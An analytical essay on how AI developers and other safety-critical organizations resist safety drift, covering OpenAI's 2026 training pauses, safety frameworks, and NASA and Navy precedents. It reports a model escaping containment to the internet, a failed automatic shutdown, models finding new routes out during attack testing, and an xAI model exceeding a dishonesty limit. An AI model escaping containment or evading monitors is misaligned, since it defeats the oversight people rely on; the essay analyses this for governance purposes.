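| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, from July | The July breach | OpenAI had to find each kind of work safe to resume | Stronger isolation |
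| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | The breach and early signs about Astra | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | A rule for pausing after an alert |
| Astra work that missed new security standards, from August 7 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Meeting the new standards | Monitoring of all Astra use with tools |
| The largest planned training run, until August 28 | Doubts about safeguards and alignment | More evidence from smaller runs, and new requirements in place | Stricter standards for large runs |
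| The affected training run on September 20, and later all training, testing and tool use of the most capable models, until October 1 | The September escape | A confirmed fix and further attack testing | Offline training and a faster stop system |

The Astra decision is the best example of the second rule at an AI developer. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on any Astra work that didn't meet the new controls because the company "cannot rule out" Critical ability, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. By contrast, six months earlier OpenAI had treated a lack of evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy as a reason to withhold safeguards.

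On August 18 OpenAI applied the same principle to single alerts. If its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), they should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This may be the most useful rule OpenAI adopted all year, because a tired engineer at night can pause the activity without proving that anything is wrong or waking an executive.

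The pauses were expensive. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the July breach alone at $4 million to $15 million, and that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. But OpenAI has said little about who decided on the pauses. TNW noted in August that OpenAI had not said who ordered the Astra slowdown, and the company does not appear to have named anyone since. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group pushed for the pauses, executives acted first, or the board's committee took part at all.

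### What counted as enough to restart

On August 18, OpenAI said it would pause its largest run while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behave as intended and accept human control. It restarted the run ten days later. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

In a published test based on the July breach, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. How much this proves depends on the number of trials. Zero failures in 20 trials would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14%, and lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 trials. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in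 12 attempts still got through the model's own defenses, and OpenAI relies on further filters and monitoring to catch these.

OpenAI named the kinds of evidence it wanted, but did not state in either announcement what result would have kept the run on hold. Readers therefore can't tell whether the company met a standard or just decided that it had seen enough. The restart on August 28 may have been justified, but OpenAI both chose the standard and judged whether it had met it, while a flagship model was delayed.

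The September escape happened 23 days after that restart. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If this alert fell under the August rule, the run continued for roughly two hours longer than it should have.

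OpenAI responded more strictly this time. It abandoned the affected run and planned to train a new model from the start. It also paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and attacked the system again to look for other weaknesses. These conditions were much clearer than August's, but OpenAI still decided when it had met them. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the attack testing, in which OpenAI's own models found new routes to the internet. OpenAI published the report on October 23, about three weeks after the pause ended, so outsiders could judge the restart only in hindsight.

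In November OpenAI introduced a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that output also stops if the system fails, which applies the second rule to a machine. This solves the mechanical problem of September, but someone or something still has to decide to stop the model.

### Writing down why a model is safe

OpenAI could stop so much work in September partly because it had written down the assumptions it was relying on. Its safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, according to a passage quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The first assumption turned out to be false, so the safety case no longer supported any run that depended on that assumption.

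*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The burden of proof is on the operator, which must identify what could go wrong, show how it controls each danger, and get the safety regulator to accept the case before operating.

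*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. On September 28, during its second pause, OpenAI extended the idea to training, writing that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and investigations of model misbehavior. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings hard-to-predict behavior. That caution is fair, but it also means that a document could satisfy the guidelines without proving much.

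In November, OpenAI described separate reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before it is released to the public. The main protection is a closed environment during research, alignment testing and close monitoring during staff use, and defenses against customer misuse for public release. The review before staff use matters because many of 2026's problems arose long before any customer had access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use that involves tools, after learning that closed environments alone could not contain its models.

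A safety case can still fail if its writers already assume the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The manufacturer had completed the aircraft's safety case about two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that it had become a paperwork exercise because nearly everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with over 30 years of service must be safe. The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved, and the case missed the danger that most likely caused the fire. The outside firm responsible for checking the work also failed to do its job.

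An AI developer that writes and judges its own safety case has even less protection than the Nimrod's crew did. OpenAI's latest proposal would give developers a common set of thresholds, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* notes that the company hasn't specified the exact threshold or how a developer would pass. Requiring proof will do little until someone settles how much is enough and who decides whether a developer has provided it.

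### A stop power that people will use

OpenAI's pauses are evidence that executives who answer for revenue will sometimes stop work, but they are weaker evidence against drift. NASA also grounded the Shuttle for defects it recognized as serious, yet in the same years it kept flying with damaged O-rings. The July and September pauses followed incidents that were clearly abnormal. Employees had reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the July breach, but the tests went ahead. The Astra slowdown is more encouraging because it came before any known harm from that model.

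Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough to keep humans in charge, and called on governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems. Such a ban would take the decision away from developers. A more modest reform would change only who can approve a restart. The engineers on duty already know enough to halt a run, and a mistaken halt wastes only some computing time. Restarting is slower and much more tempting, so it should need a signature from someone who isn't responsible for the release date. American nuclear plants that exceed a safety limit already need the regulator's agreement to restart.

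OpenAI could require its existing Safety and Security Committee to approve the end of any pause on its most capable models, after reading a safety case and an outside assessor's view of it. At the start of each pause, the company could also publicly name at least one test result that would keep the work on hold.

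## Which developers have put such measures in writing?

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, where a developer would be expected to commit to measures against drift. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all twelve had some provision for accountability and for updating the framework. Nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development.

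These counts make the companies look more alike than they are, because they include every clause, however little the company promises in it. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, both have a clause about updating their frameworks, but only Magic's would slow down a change. Naver wrote only that it would keep its framework up to date. Magic can't raise the test score that triggers its full safety checks without its board's approval and input from outside advisers.

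### Grading the promises

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve frameworks on how much each company promised. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on them from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". The overall score is a weighted average in which governance counts for a quarter.

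| Developer | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |
| Best clause on every criterion | 54% | 75% |

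A company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, which includes most of the remedies against drift. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banking or aviation, whereas good methods for analyzing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, most developers lack written governance because they haven't adopted practices that already exist.

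The 54% figure is probably somewhat too high. It combines the highest of twelve partly subjective marks on each criterion, so one generous mark can raise it but one harsh mark rarely lowers it. Sixteen of the 65 best marks also went to companies outside the five leading developers, and those companies may promise more because they have few dangerous models to hold back. The graders disclose that their organization, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

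The scores are for frameworks as they stood in 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all replaced theirs since. Anthropic's score is for a version that still contained its pledge to pause. Rankings also depend on what the graders count. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers more than frameworks, moved Meta up to fourth and xAI down to seventh.

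### Changes and outside review

In February 2025, Google DeepMind named three internal councils in its framework. Stelling and colleagues record that by September it had replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has a new three-sentence section on governance that names no body or officer. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review each update, and the changelog lists the changes but gives reasons for few of them.

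In the text that METR quotes, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews any change to its framework before the company adopts it, and the company discusses possible improvements every six months. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) makes a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for updates. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, and either of them can approve a model for deployment. Amazon promises to revisit its framework at least once a year. xAI (2026) promises only periodic review and doesn't say who approves a change.

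Few developers commit to an outside check. G42 promises a yearly external audit, and Anthropic promises a yearly review of whether it followed its own procedures. Google DeepMind and Meta involve outside experts "where appropriate". Microsoft submits its framework to independent internal audit, which is weaker than outside review but still unusual, since seven of the twelve companies assessed scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Anthropic has since moved toward such a promise by letting its reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential.

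The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is still current, makes some measures mandatory and others optional. OpenAI must publish its reasons for major deployments, but it brings in outside testers only "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it. Stelling and colleagues point out that leadership can also make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. OpenAI could therefore comply with the framework and still release a model that no outsider had tested and the Safety Advisory Group had not discussed.

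### Objections and exceptions

Some of these companies offer a way to report breaches, but none promises in its framework to answer an employee who objects to a decision that breaks no rule. Microsoft's employees can raise concerns about the framework and how the company applies it, anonymously if they wish and with protection from retaliation.

In April 2026 Meta was still "developing further protocols" for such reports. It planned to keep the person reporting informed and protect them from retaliation. But every report would go to an internal governance team and to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee who thought those two had wrongly approved a model would therefore be complaining to them. Anthropic has a similar problem with its Responsible Scaling Officer, but it lets staff choose another recipient.

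xAI's wording has become weaker. Its 2025 framework, as METR quotes it, told employees that they had whistleblower protections for reporting imminent threats to government agencies. In the June 2026 version, xAI merely lists "employee escalation" among the ways it might learn of an incident. California law still protects many of these employees, whatever the framework contains.

Written rules for temporary exceptions are harder to find than any other measure. The frameworks instead contain flexible wording that makes exceptions unnecessary. Meta will tighten access to the weights of models in its most dangerous category as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each threshold, and in April 2026 it raised several levels to guard better against insiders. But it may accept a lower level if its security is at least as good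 as that of comparable models. A company that relies on such a clause does not record an exception, so no expiry date applies.

One of Google DeepMind's clauses comes close to what NASA did with the O-rings. The company sets alert thresholds a little below its main capability thresholds, as an early warning. When a model crosses one, staff assess the danger and draw up a response. If they find that the risk is acceptable and the main threshold is still distant, the response "may include updating the alert threshold". Raising the threshold can be sensible if it was set too low, but it could also become the usual response to a harmless alert. Google DeepMind doesn't promise to compare the new level with the original one or to publish the change.

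### Stopping

Meta's current clause on stopping development uses a softer verb than the 2025 version but has a stricter trigger, and on balance it looks tougher. Meta has dropped the promise to "stop development" from the matching sentence. It now says that it will continue developing a model with a critical risk only once it has tested safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower", though a table in the same document gives the target as only "acceptable levels". The clause now covers development that could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas the old version covered only models that would "uniquely" enable one.

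Meta has also published one of the clearest rules for holding back a model until someone shows that it is safe. Testers give the model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If it succeeds on at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta rates it as high-risk and doesn't deploy it until harder tests are complete.

Under Amazon's rule, models "may not be publicly released unless safeguards are applied". Its senior leaders approve the safeguards, and a report that a model has crossed a threshold goes to the head of the team that built it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. METR doesn't count Amazon among the developers with conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind releases a model past a threshold only after a governance function that it doesn't name accepts the remaining risk. During development, it requires adequate security but not safeguards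 against misuse.

### Developers and measures compared

In the table, "binding" means the developer has made a commitment specific enough that someone with full access to the company could prove a breach. "Intention" covers softer wording, such as "may" or "where appropriate", and measures still in preparation. "Not established" means the published wording leaves the question open, for example by referring to a body without naming it. The entries for Microsoft and Amazon reflect their frameworks as of late 2025.

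| Developer | Named reviewer of changes | Outside review | Channel for reporting breaches | Exceptions that expire | Holding back a release | Halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Binding | Binding | Binding | Not established | Binding | Binding |
| OpenAI | Binding | Intention | Binding | Not mentioned | Binding | Binding |
| Google DeepMind | Not established | Intention | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Binding | Intention |
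| Meta | Not established | Intention | Intention | Not established | Binding | Binding |
| Microsoft | Binding | Intention | Binding | Not established | Binding | Binding |
| Amazon | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Binding | Not mentioned |
| xAI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Intention | Not mentioned | Binding | Binding |

Anthropic's entries on stopping are borderline because its promises to delay depend on evidence about competitors that it may seldom have. The promises still count as binding, since someone could prove a breach if Anthropic had that evidence and went ahead anyway.

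xAI's entries on stopping are borderline for a different reason. xAI will "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This covers every model at every stage, whatever competitors do. But xAI gives no number for "acceptable" and doesn't say who decides, so the only breach anyone could prove is that it made no determination at all. If a system already in use became dangerous, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" that system.

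The last two columns contain the most binding entries but are probably the least informative, because nearly every such promise depends on the developer's own view of what is acceptable or sufficient. Judged by those columns alone, xAI looks as committed to stopping as Anthropic, but Anthropic held back its next model for at least six weeks in 2026 when its policy apparently did not require it.

Chinese developers are missing from the table because none of those checked had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI among six companies that had agreed to international safety commitments but had not yet published a framework. Stelling and colleagues report that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

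### Where outsiders could check

Outsiders have been able to check whether developers kept their promises in only a handful of cases, nearly all of which involved a public document or a number. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although it had promised to share such results. Critics made accusations about an xAI coding model that exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty, Google's Deep Think update and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex because they could compare each release with a requirement the company had published. In other cases, such as Anthropic's unfiltered contractors, the public knows about the lapse only because the company reported it.

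None of these cases tested a clause about who approves changes or how the company handles objections. An outsider can see that a model card is missing, but not that a committee never met. Promises about governance therefore need checking by an auditor or embedded assessor far more than promises to publish do.

Numeric thresholds make a company's compliance easier to check, which also gives the company a reason to remove them. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking, and the final version of August 2025 omitted the capability thresholds, as Stelling and colleagues note. In December, xAI (2025) still described its framework as containing "quantitative thresholds". The June 2026 version has none, so it also drops the limit on dishonesty. xAI may have had good reasons, since a single test score is a crude measure of honesty, but the framework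 gives none and has no changelog.

Meta, by contrast, has moved toward measurable standards. As an example of its standard for biology, it says that a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when users try typical tricks to get around its safeguards. The second figure is lenient, because a model could give unsafe answers to 60% of those attempts and still pass. But an outsider with the questions could test a released model against the standard and argue that 40% is too low, whereas the word "acceptable" gives no figure to dispute. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the framework together with a safety report on the company's Muse Spark model, so Meta at least kept its promise to publish such reports at the start.

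### What silence can show

A developer that doesn't mention a measure may still have it. Google DeepMind's councils may still meet regularly even though it no longer publishes their names, and OpenAI's practice in 2026 was stricter than its written framework. Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores could be too low for a careful company that publishes little, or too high for a careless one that writes well.

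Silence about a measure is stronger evidence of its absence when a company that had the measure would be likely to mention it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all developers keep an exception registry. If 40% of those would mention it publicly, silence lowers the chance that a given developer has one from 50% to about 38% (0.3 ÷ 0.8). If 90% would mention it, the chance falls to about 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). Companies like to advertise outside audits, so if a framework doesn't mention one, there is probably no regular audit. A list of open exceptions is embarrassing and useful to attackers, so silence about it is much weaker evidence that the company doesn't keep one.

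A deleted promise is better evidence that a company doesn't follow a practice than the absence of any promise, because somebody decided to remove it. But the company may have kept the practice and deleted the promise only because California's SB 53 makes specific promises legally risky.

Nobody outside a company can hold it to a measure it hasn't published. A new chief executive could quickly end an unpublished procedure without the public or a regulator knowing. A developer with a good reason to keep a procedure private could still let an embedded assessor read it, check that staff follow it, and say so publicly.

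## Do such reforms last when pressure returns?

Safety promises are easiest to keep just after an accident, when money is available and few people want to argue for going faster. NASA has the longest record of how such reforms fare later. It reformed after losing Challenger in 1986, lost Columbia in 2003, reformed again, and in 2026 published a harsh report on its own conduct on another crewed flight.

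### What became of the Challenger reforms

NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster joint before it flew the Shuttle again in September 1988. It also made many of the organizational changes the Presidential Commission had recommended. The table draws mainly on the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003).

| Reform after Challenger | What had become of it by 2003 |
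|---|---|
| A new booster joint | Still in use, with no further loss |
| A headquarters safety office with "direct authority" across NASA | NASA created the office but never gave it that authority |
| Shuttle managers move from Houston to headquarters | NASA moved them back in 1996 |
| A flight rate that matches resources | The budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, while the space station imposed new deadlines |
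| No more treating the Shuttle as a routine vehicle | NASA mostly dropped the word "operational" but still planned as if launches could keep to a timetable |

The engineering change lasted, but most of the organizational ones did not. Each NASA center kept its own safety staff, who got most of their money from the projects they checked. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990, but NASA did not change it. In 1996 NASA began transferring much of the Shuttle's daily work, and substantial responsibility for safety, to a single contractor. It also dropped tens of thousands of government inspections. In 1999 an outside team warned that the program was using past success to justify more risk. Two years later a NASA official testified that the Shuttle's risk had fallen by more than a factor of five.

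The Columbia accident happened under a weaker version of the reform that the Presidential Commission had asked for. The safety office had a new name and a place at headquarters but little power over the people it monitored. The accident is therefore a poor test of the commission's own proposal.

### How foam became routine

Insulating foam covered the Shuttle's external fuel tank. The original design did not allow for pieces to break off and hit the spacecraft. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the front of the tank, had shed pieces on at least seven flights.

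| Flight | Foam lost from the ramp | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | A piece 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the damaged tiles and closed the problem without correcting its cause |
| January 1990 | Part of a gouge up to 28 inches wide | Blamed trapped gas and made small vent holes in nearby foam |
| June 1992 | A piece about 26 by 10 inches | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another no safety issue at all |
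| October 1992 and March 1994 | Smaller pieces | Nobody noticed until after Columbia |
| October 2002 | A piece 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Ordered a study of the cause and kept flying |
| January 2003 | The piece that struck Columbia's wing | |

NASA had classed every earlier known loss of foam from the external tank's bipod ramp as an In-Flight Anomaly, which required someone to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. In October 2002, the agency's photo analysts recommended the same label for a new loss. Managers instead assigned an "action," which did not block launches. They set its deadline after the next planned launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

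At the review for the next launch, the tank's manager noted that foam had never endangered a Shuttle in 112 flights, including three with known losses from the ramp. Only those three flights provide much evidence about the danger from the ramp. Three harmless losses are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as 63% that the next one would be fatal (0.37^3 ≈ 0.05). NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance per flight that the foam would stay on. The investigators later counted seven losses in 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss over the next two flights was about 19%, compared with 2% by the safety office's estimate.

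On January 16, 2003, foam hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. While the Shuttle was in orbit, managers told the engineers who wanted pictures of the wing to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for them, but did not explain how. As in 1986, the engineers had to prove the danger, and they did not have the pictures that might have proved it. Hot gas entered through the damage during re-entry, 16 days after launch, and destroyed the Shuttle, killing all seven crew members.

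The resemblance to the O-rings is close, but it isn't independent support for Vaughan's theory. She largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). However, the changed labels and missed deadlines are in NASA's own records and don't depend on her interpretation.

### Starliner

In June 2024 two astronauts flew to the International Space Station on the first crewed test of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move toward the station. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA brought it home empty in September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft the following March.

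Thrusters had also failed on both uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes the investigators' finding that NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", meaning the thrusters might get hotter than their tested limits. Some staff felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. In 41 of the 60 months before the flight, a launch was scheduled within the next six months. According to a passage from the investigation quoted in SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026), leaders seemed "overly risk-tolerant and dismissive of dissenting views".

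NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, declared the Starliner flight a "Type A mishap", the agency's most serious category, only in February 2026. ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026) reports that he thought NASA should have done so from the start and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing in the program. In 2002, managers had likewise avoided the label that would have required a closer look at the foam.

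But drift doesn't explain everything that went wrong with Starliner. The investigators blamed a hands-off contract that left NASA knowing too little about the capsule. One required backup for the engine burn that starts the return to Earth had been missing since early development, but nobody identified the gap until shortly before the crewed flight, so people couldn't have grown used to it before then. NASA (2026) also concedes that its wish for two companies that could carry astronauts influenced engineering decisions. That wish was partly about safety, since a second spacecraft is useful if the first has to stop flying.

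The mission also ended better. Investigators judged it "ultimately successful in preserving crew safety" (Michigan Public, 2026). Another thruster failed during the empty capsule's return, leaving only one working thruster to control the capsule in one direction. If that one had failed with astronauts aboard, they would have died. NASA's caution was therefore worthwhile, and its reforms after Columbia may have contributed to it. A simpler explanation is that SpaceX could bring the crew home, so NASA gave up much less by being cautious than it would have in 1986 or 2003.

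### What one agency's record can prove

NASA's history shows that an organization can study its own drift in detail, reform, and drift again. It can't show how often this happens, because investigators write long reports about organizations that have accidents, while a company whose reforms worked would attract little attention.

The Shuttle's record also doesn't prove that the reforms were useless. NASA lost a Shuttle on the 25th flight and another 88 flights later, in 2003, then flew 22 times without a loss before retiring the fleet in 2011. These numbers are too small to establish the steady improvement they seem to show. If the risk after 2003 had stayed at the earlier average of two losses in 113 flights, NASA would still have had a 68% chance of 22 safe flights.

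### Sixty years of SUBSAFE

The US Navy's SUBSAFE program is the best-known reform that seems to have lasted. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat in the 48 years before the program began in 1963. It has lost only one since, the Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 21.

The comparison is too generous to SUBSAFE, because the earlier period includes two world wars and some very primitive submarines. Only three of the 16 sank after 1945. Even at that slower rate, the Navy would have lost about ten since 1963, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Better designs, navigation and training are more plausible alternative explanations. The fleet also changed from diesel to nuclear power and later shrank, and there was no similar fleet without SUBSAFE for comparison.

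The loss of Scorpion is hard to use as evidence for either side. The Navy has maintained that SUBSAFE would not have prevented it, but NAVSEA, the Navy command that oversees submarine construction, says the submarine sank for unknown reasons. If the cause is unknown, nobody can be sure whether SUBSAFE would have prevented the loss.

SUBSAFE is also narrower than its reputation suggests. It is meant to keep water out of a submarine and help the crew recover if water gets in. EB Landing's *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher* (2022), from a submarine builder, reports that three certified submarines survived serious collisions. Their survival is good evidence of strong hulls, but SUBSAFE did not prevent the collisions.

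Several features may explain why the program lasted. The Columbia investigators observed that its requirements were clear, that the Navy seldom granted waivers and that a separate organization checked compliance. The program's budget was also relatively safe from cuts, and the Navy trained people extensively on the Thresher and Scorpion accidents. NASA had no comparable training on its own disasters. The Navy also kept changing the program, revising the safety criterion 37 times in the first 11 years, according to Navy testimony published by SpaceRef.

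Even so, part of the system failed. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests on at least 240 batches of steel for Navy submarines. The Navy relied on those results throughout, though no submarine sank because of them. An independent authority can keep its own standards strict and still miss what a supplier is doing.

The Navy also had an advantage that AI developers lack. It faced pressure from the Soviet fleet, but it would not have gone out of business if a submarine arrived a year late.

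### Can drift absorb the new rules?

The strongest general objection to remedies borrowed from other industries is Barkett and colleagues' warning that added rules may not stop drift, because an organization can follow the new rules as faithfully as the old ones.

After the Challenger accident, NASA tried to prevent another by separating "in-family" problems, which were within its engineers' experience, from "out-of-family" problems, which were not. It sensibly wanted new problems to get more attention, but a problem that kept recurring became in-family for that very reason and then got less. NASA classified foam strikes as in-family even though they violated the Shuttle's design requirements. The procedure thus made it easier for NASA to get used to foam strikes, one of which later destroyed Columbia.

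Unlike an extra form, some measures change who makes a decision and when. The two kinds of measure would have had quite different effects on how NASA handled the shuttle's foam loss in October 2002.

An independent decision-maker would probably have helped most. The photo analysts wanted the stricter label for the foam loss, but the Shuttle's program manager chaired the meeting where it was rejected. If someone outside the program had chosen the label, the Shuttle could have been grounded until engineers explained the foam loss.

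An expiry date would have helped only if it had real consequences. The foam study had a deadline, but the managers who wanted to fly could move it. NASA already had a rule that stopped launches, and the managers avoided it by relabeling the foam loss. A rule triggered by the event would have been harder to avoid. For example, any loss of foam above a set size could have stopped launches until an outside engineer accepted the explanation.

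Publication alone looks like the weakest reform. In 1999, outsiders criticized the Shuttle program's reliance on past success, and NASA responded by forming a team to plan improvements. Publication works only when someone can act on it, such as a regulator or a customer who can go elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that independent checks improve results. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that is not responsible for cost or schedule, follows each US Air Force launch from design to countdown and certifies that the rocket is ready. The Columbia investigators cite a failure rate of 2.9% for these launches, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The figures come from an Aerospace briefing, and the military may have bought more reliable rockets, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the corporation's checks.

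The objection also applies to independent bodies, although they weaken more slowly. NASA gave up the personal warrants of its independent technical authority within a few years, and a budget cut can weaken a safety office without changing its formal powers. Separate funding and a legal mandate would help because anyone who wanted to weaken the body would have to do so openly.

### Paperwork that makes nothing safer

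Safety rules can last without making work any safer. In *Safety clutter* (2018), Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues use the title phrase for the buildup of such procedures, documents and meetings. Some duplicate one another, and others apply a precaution meant for one dangerous job to every job. Clutter accumulates because adding a safety rule is easy, while anyone who removes one risks being blamed for the next accident. Staff also get used to signing forms without thinking, which makes the useful forms less effective too.

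In a related paper, *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Rae and Provan distinguish the activities an organization performs for safety from the actual prevention of harm. Some of those activities also reassure managers or show a regulator that the company is careful. These purposes can be legitimate, but people may mistake the reassurance for protection, as they apparently did at NASA. The Columbia investigators complained of processes that produced "massive amounts of data and unwarranted consensus". They also thought that so many people had to sign off on a launch that in effect nobody was accountable for it.

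Much of this research is conceptual or based on interviews, so it gives little idea of how much paperwork is useless. Surgery has better data. In a 2009 study by Alex Haynes and colleagues, the death rate after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world adopted a short safety checklist. A 2014 study by David Urbach and colleagues covered 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, after the province had in effect made checklists compulsory. The hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that chance could explain.

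The Ontario teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the boxes were meant to prompt. But Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement, and the first study had no control group. Together, the studies are a good reason not to treat a high completion rate as evidence of safety.

An AI developer could test whether a review is useful by planting a mistake. Someone could submit a change request with a serious hidden flaw, such as a miss rate calculated from the wrong test, and see whether the reviewers notice. If they approve it several times in a row, the developer should repair or replace the review. This is fairer than deleting forms that never change a decision, because a review meant for rare dangers might properly approve everything for years.

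### Can any organization prevent disaster?

Stopping drift would not prevent accidents that have other causes. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. Their parts interact in so many ways that small failures combine unexpectedly, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one event triggers the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, because each device is another part that can fail or interact with the others.

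Researchers such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts reached a more hopeful conclusion. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that had run for years with very few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training and a willingness to let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. Their work is known as high-reliability theory.

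Scott Sagan tested both views on the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favor the optimists, but he found a long list of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

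A long safe record can't easily settle the dispute, because Perrow's supporters can reply that the accident hasn't happened yet. By 2003 the Navy had run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. An accident rate above about one in 1,800 reactor-years is therefore unlikely, but a rate of one in 10,000 would be consistent with the record.

The Columbia investigators found neither theory entirely suitable and borrowed from both. That seems sensible, since the accident happened when foam that had fallen off before fell off again and hit the wing, not through a mysterious interaction of parts. A better organization could have prevented this, even if Perrow is right about other accidents.

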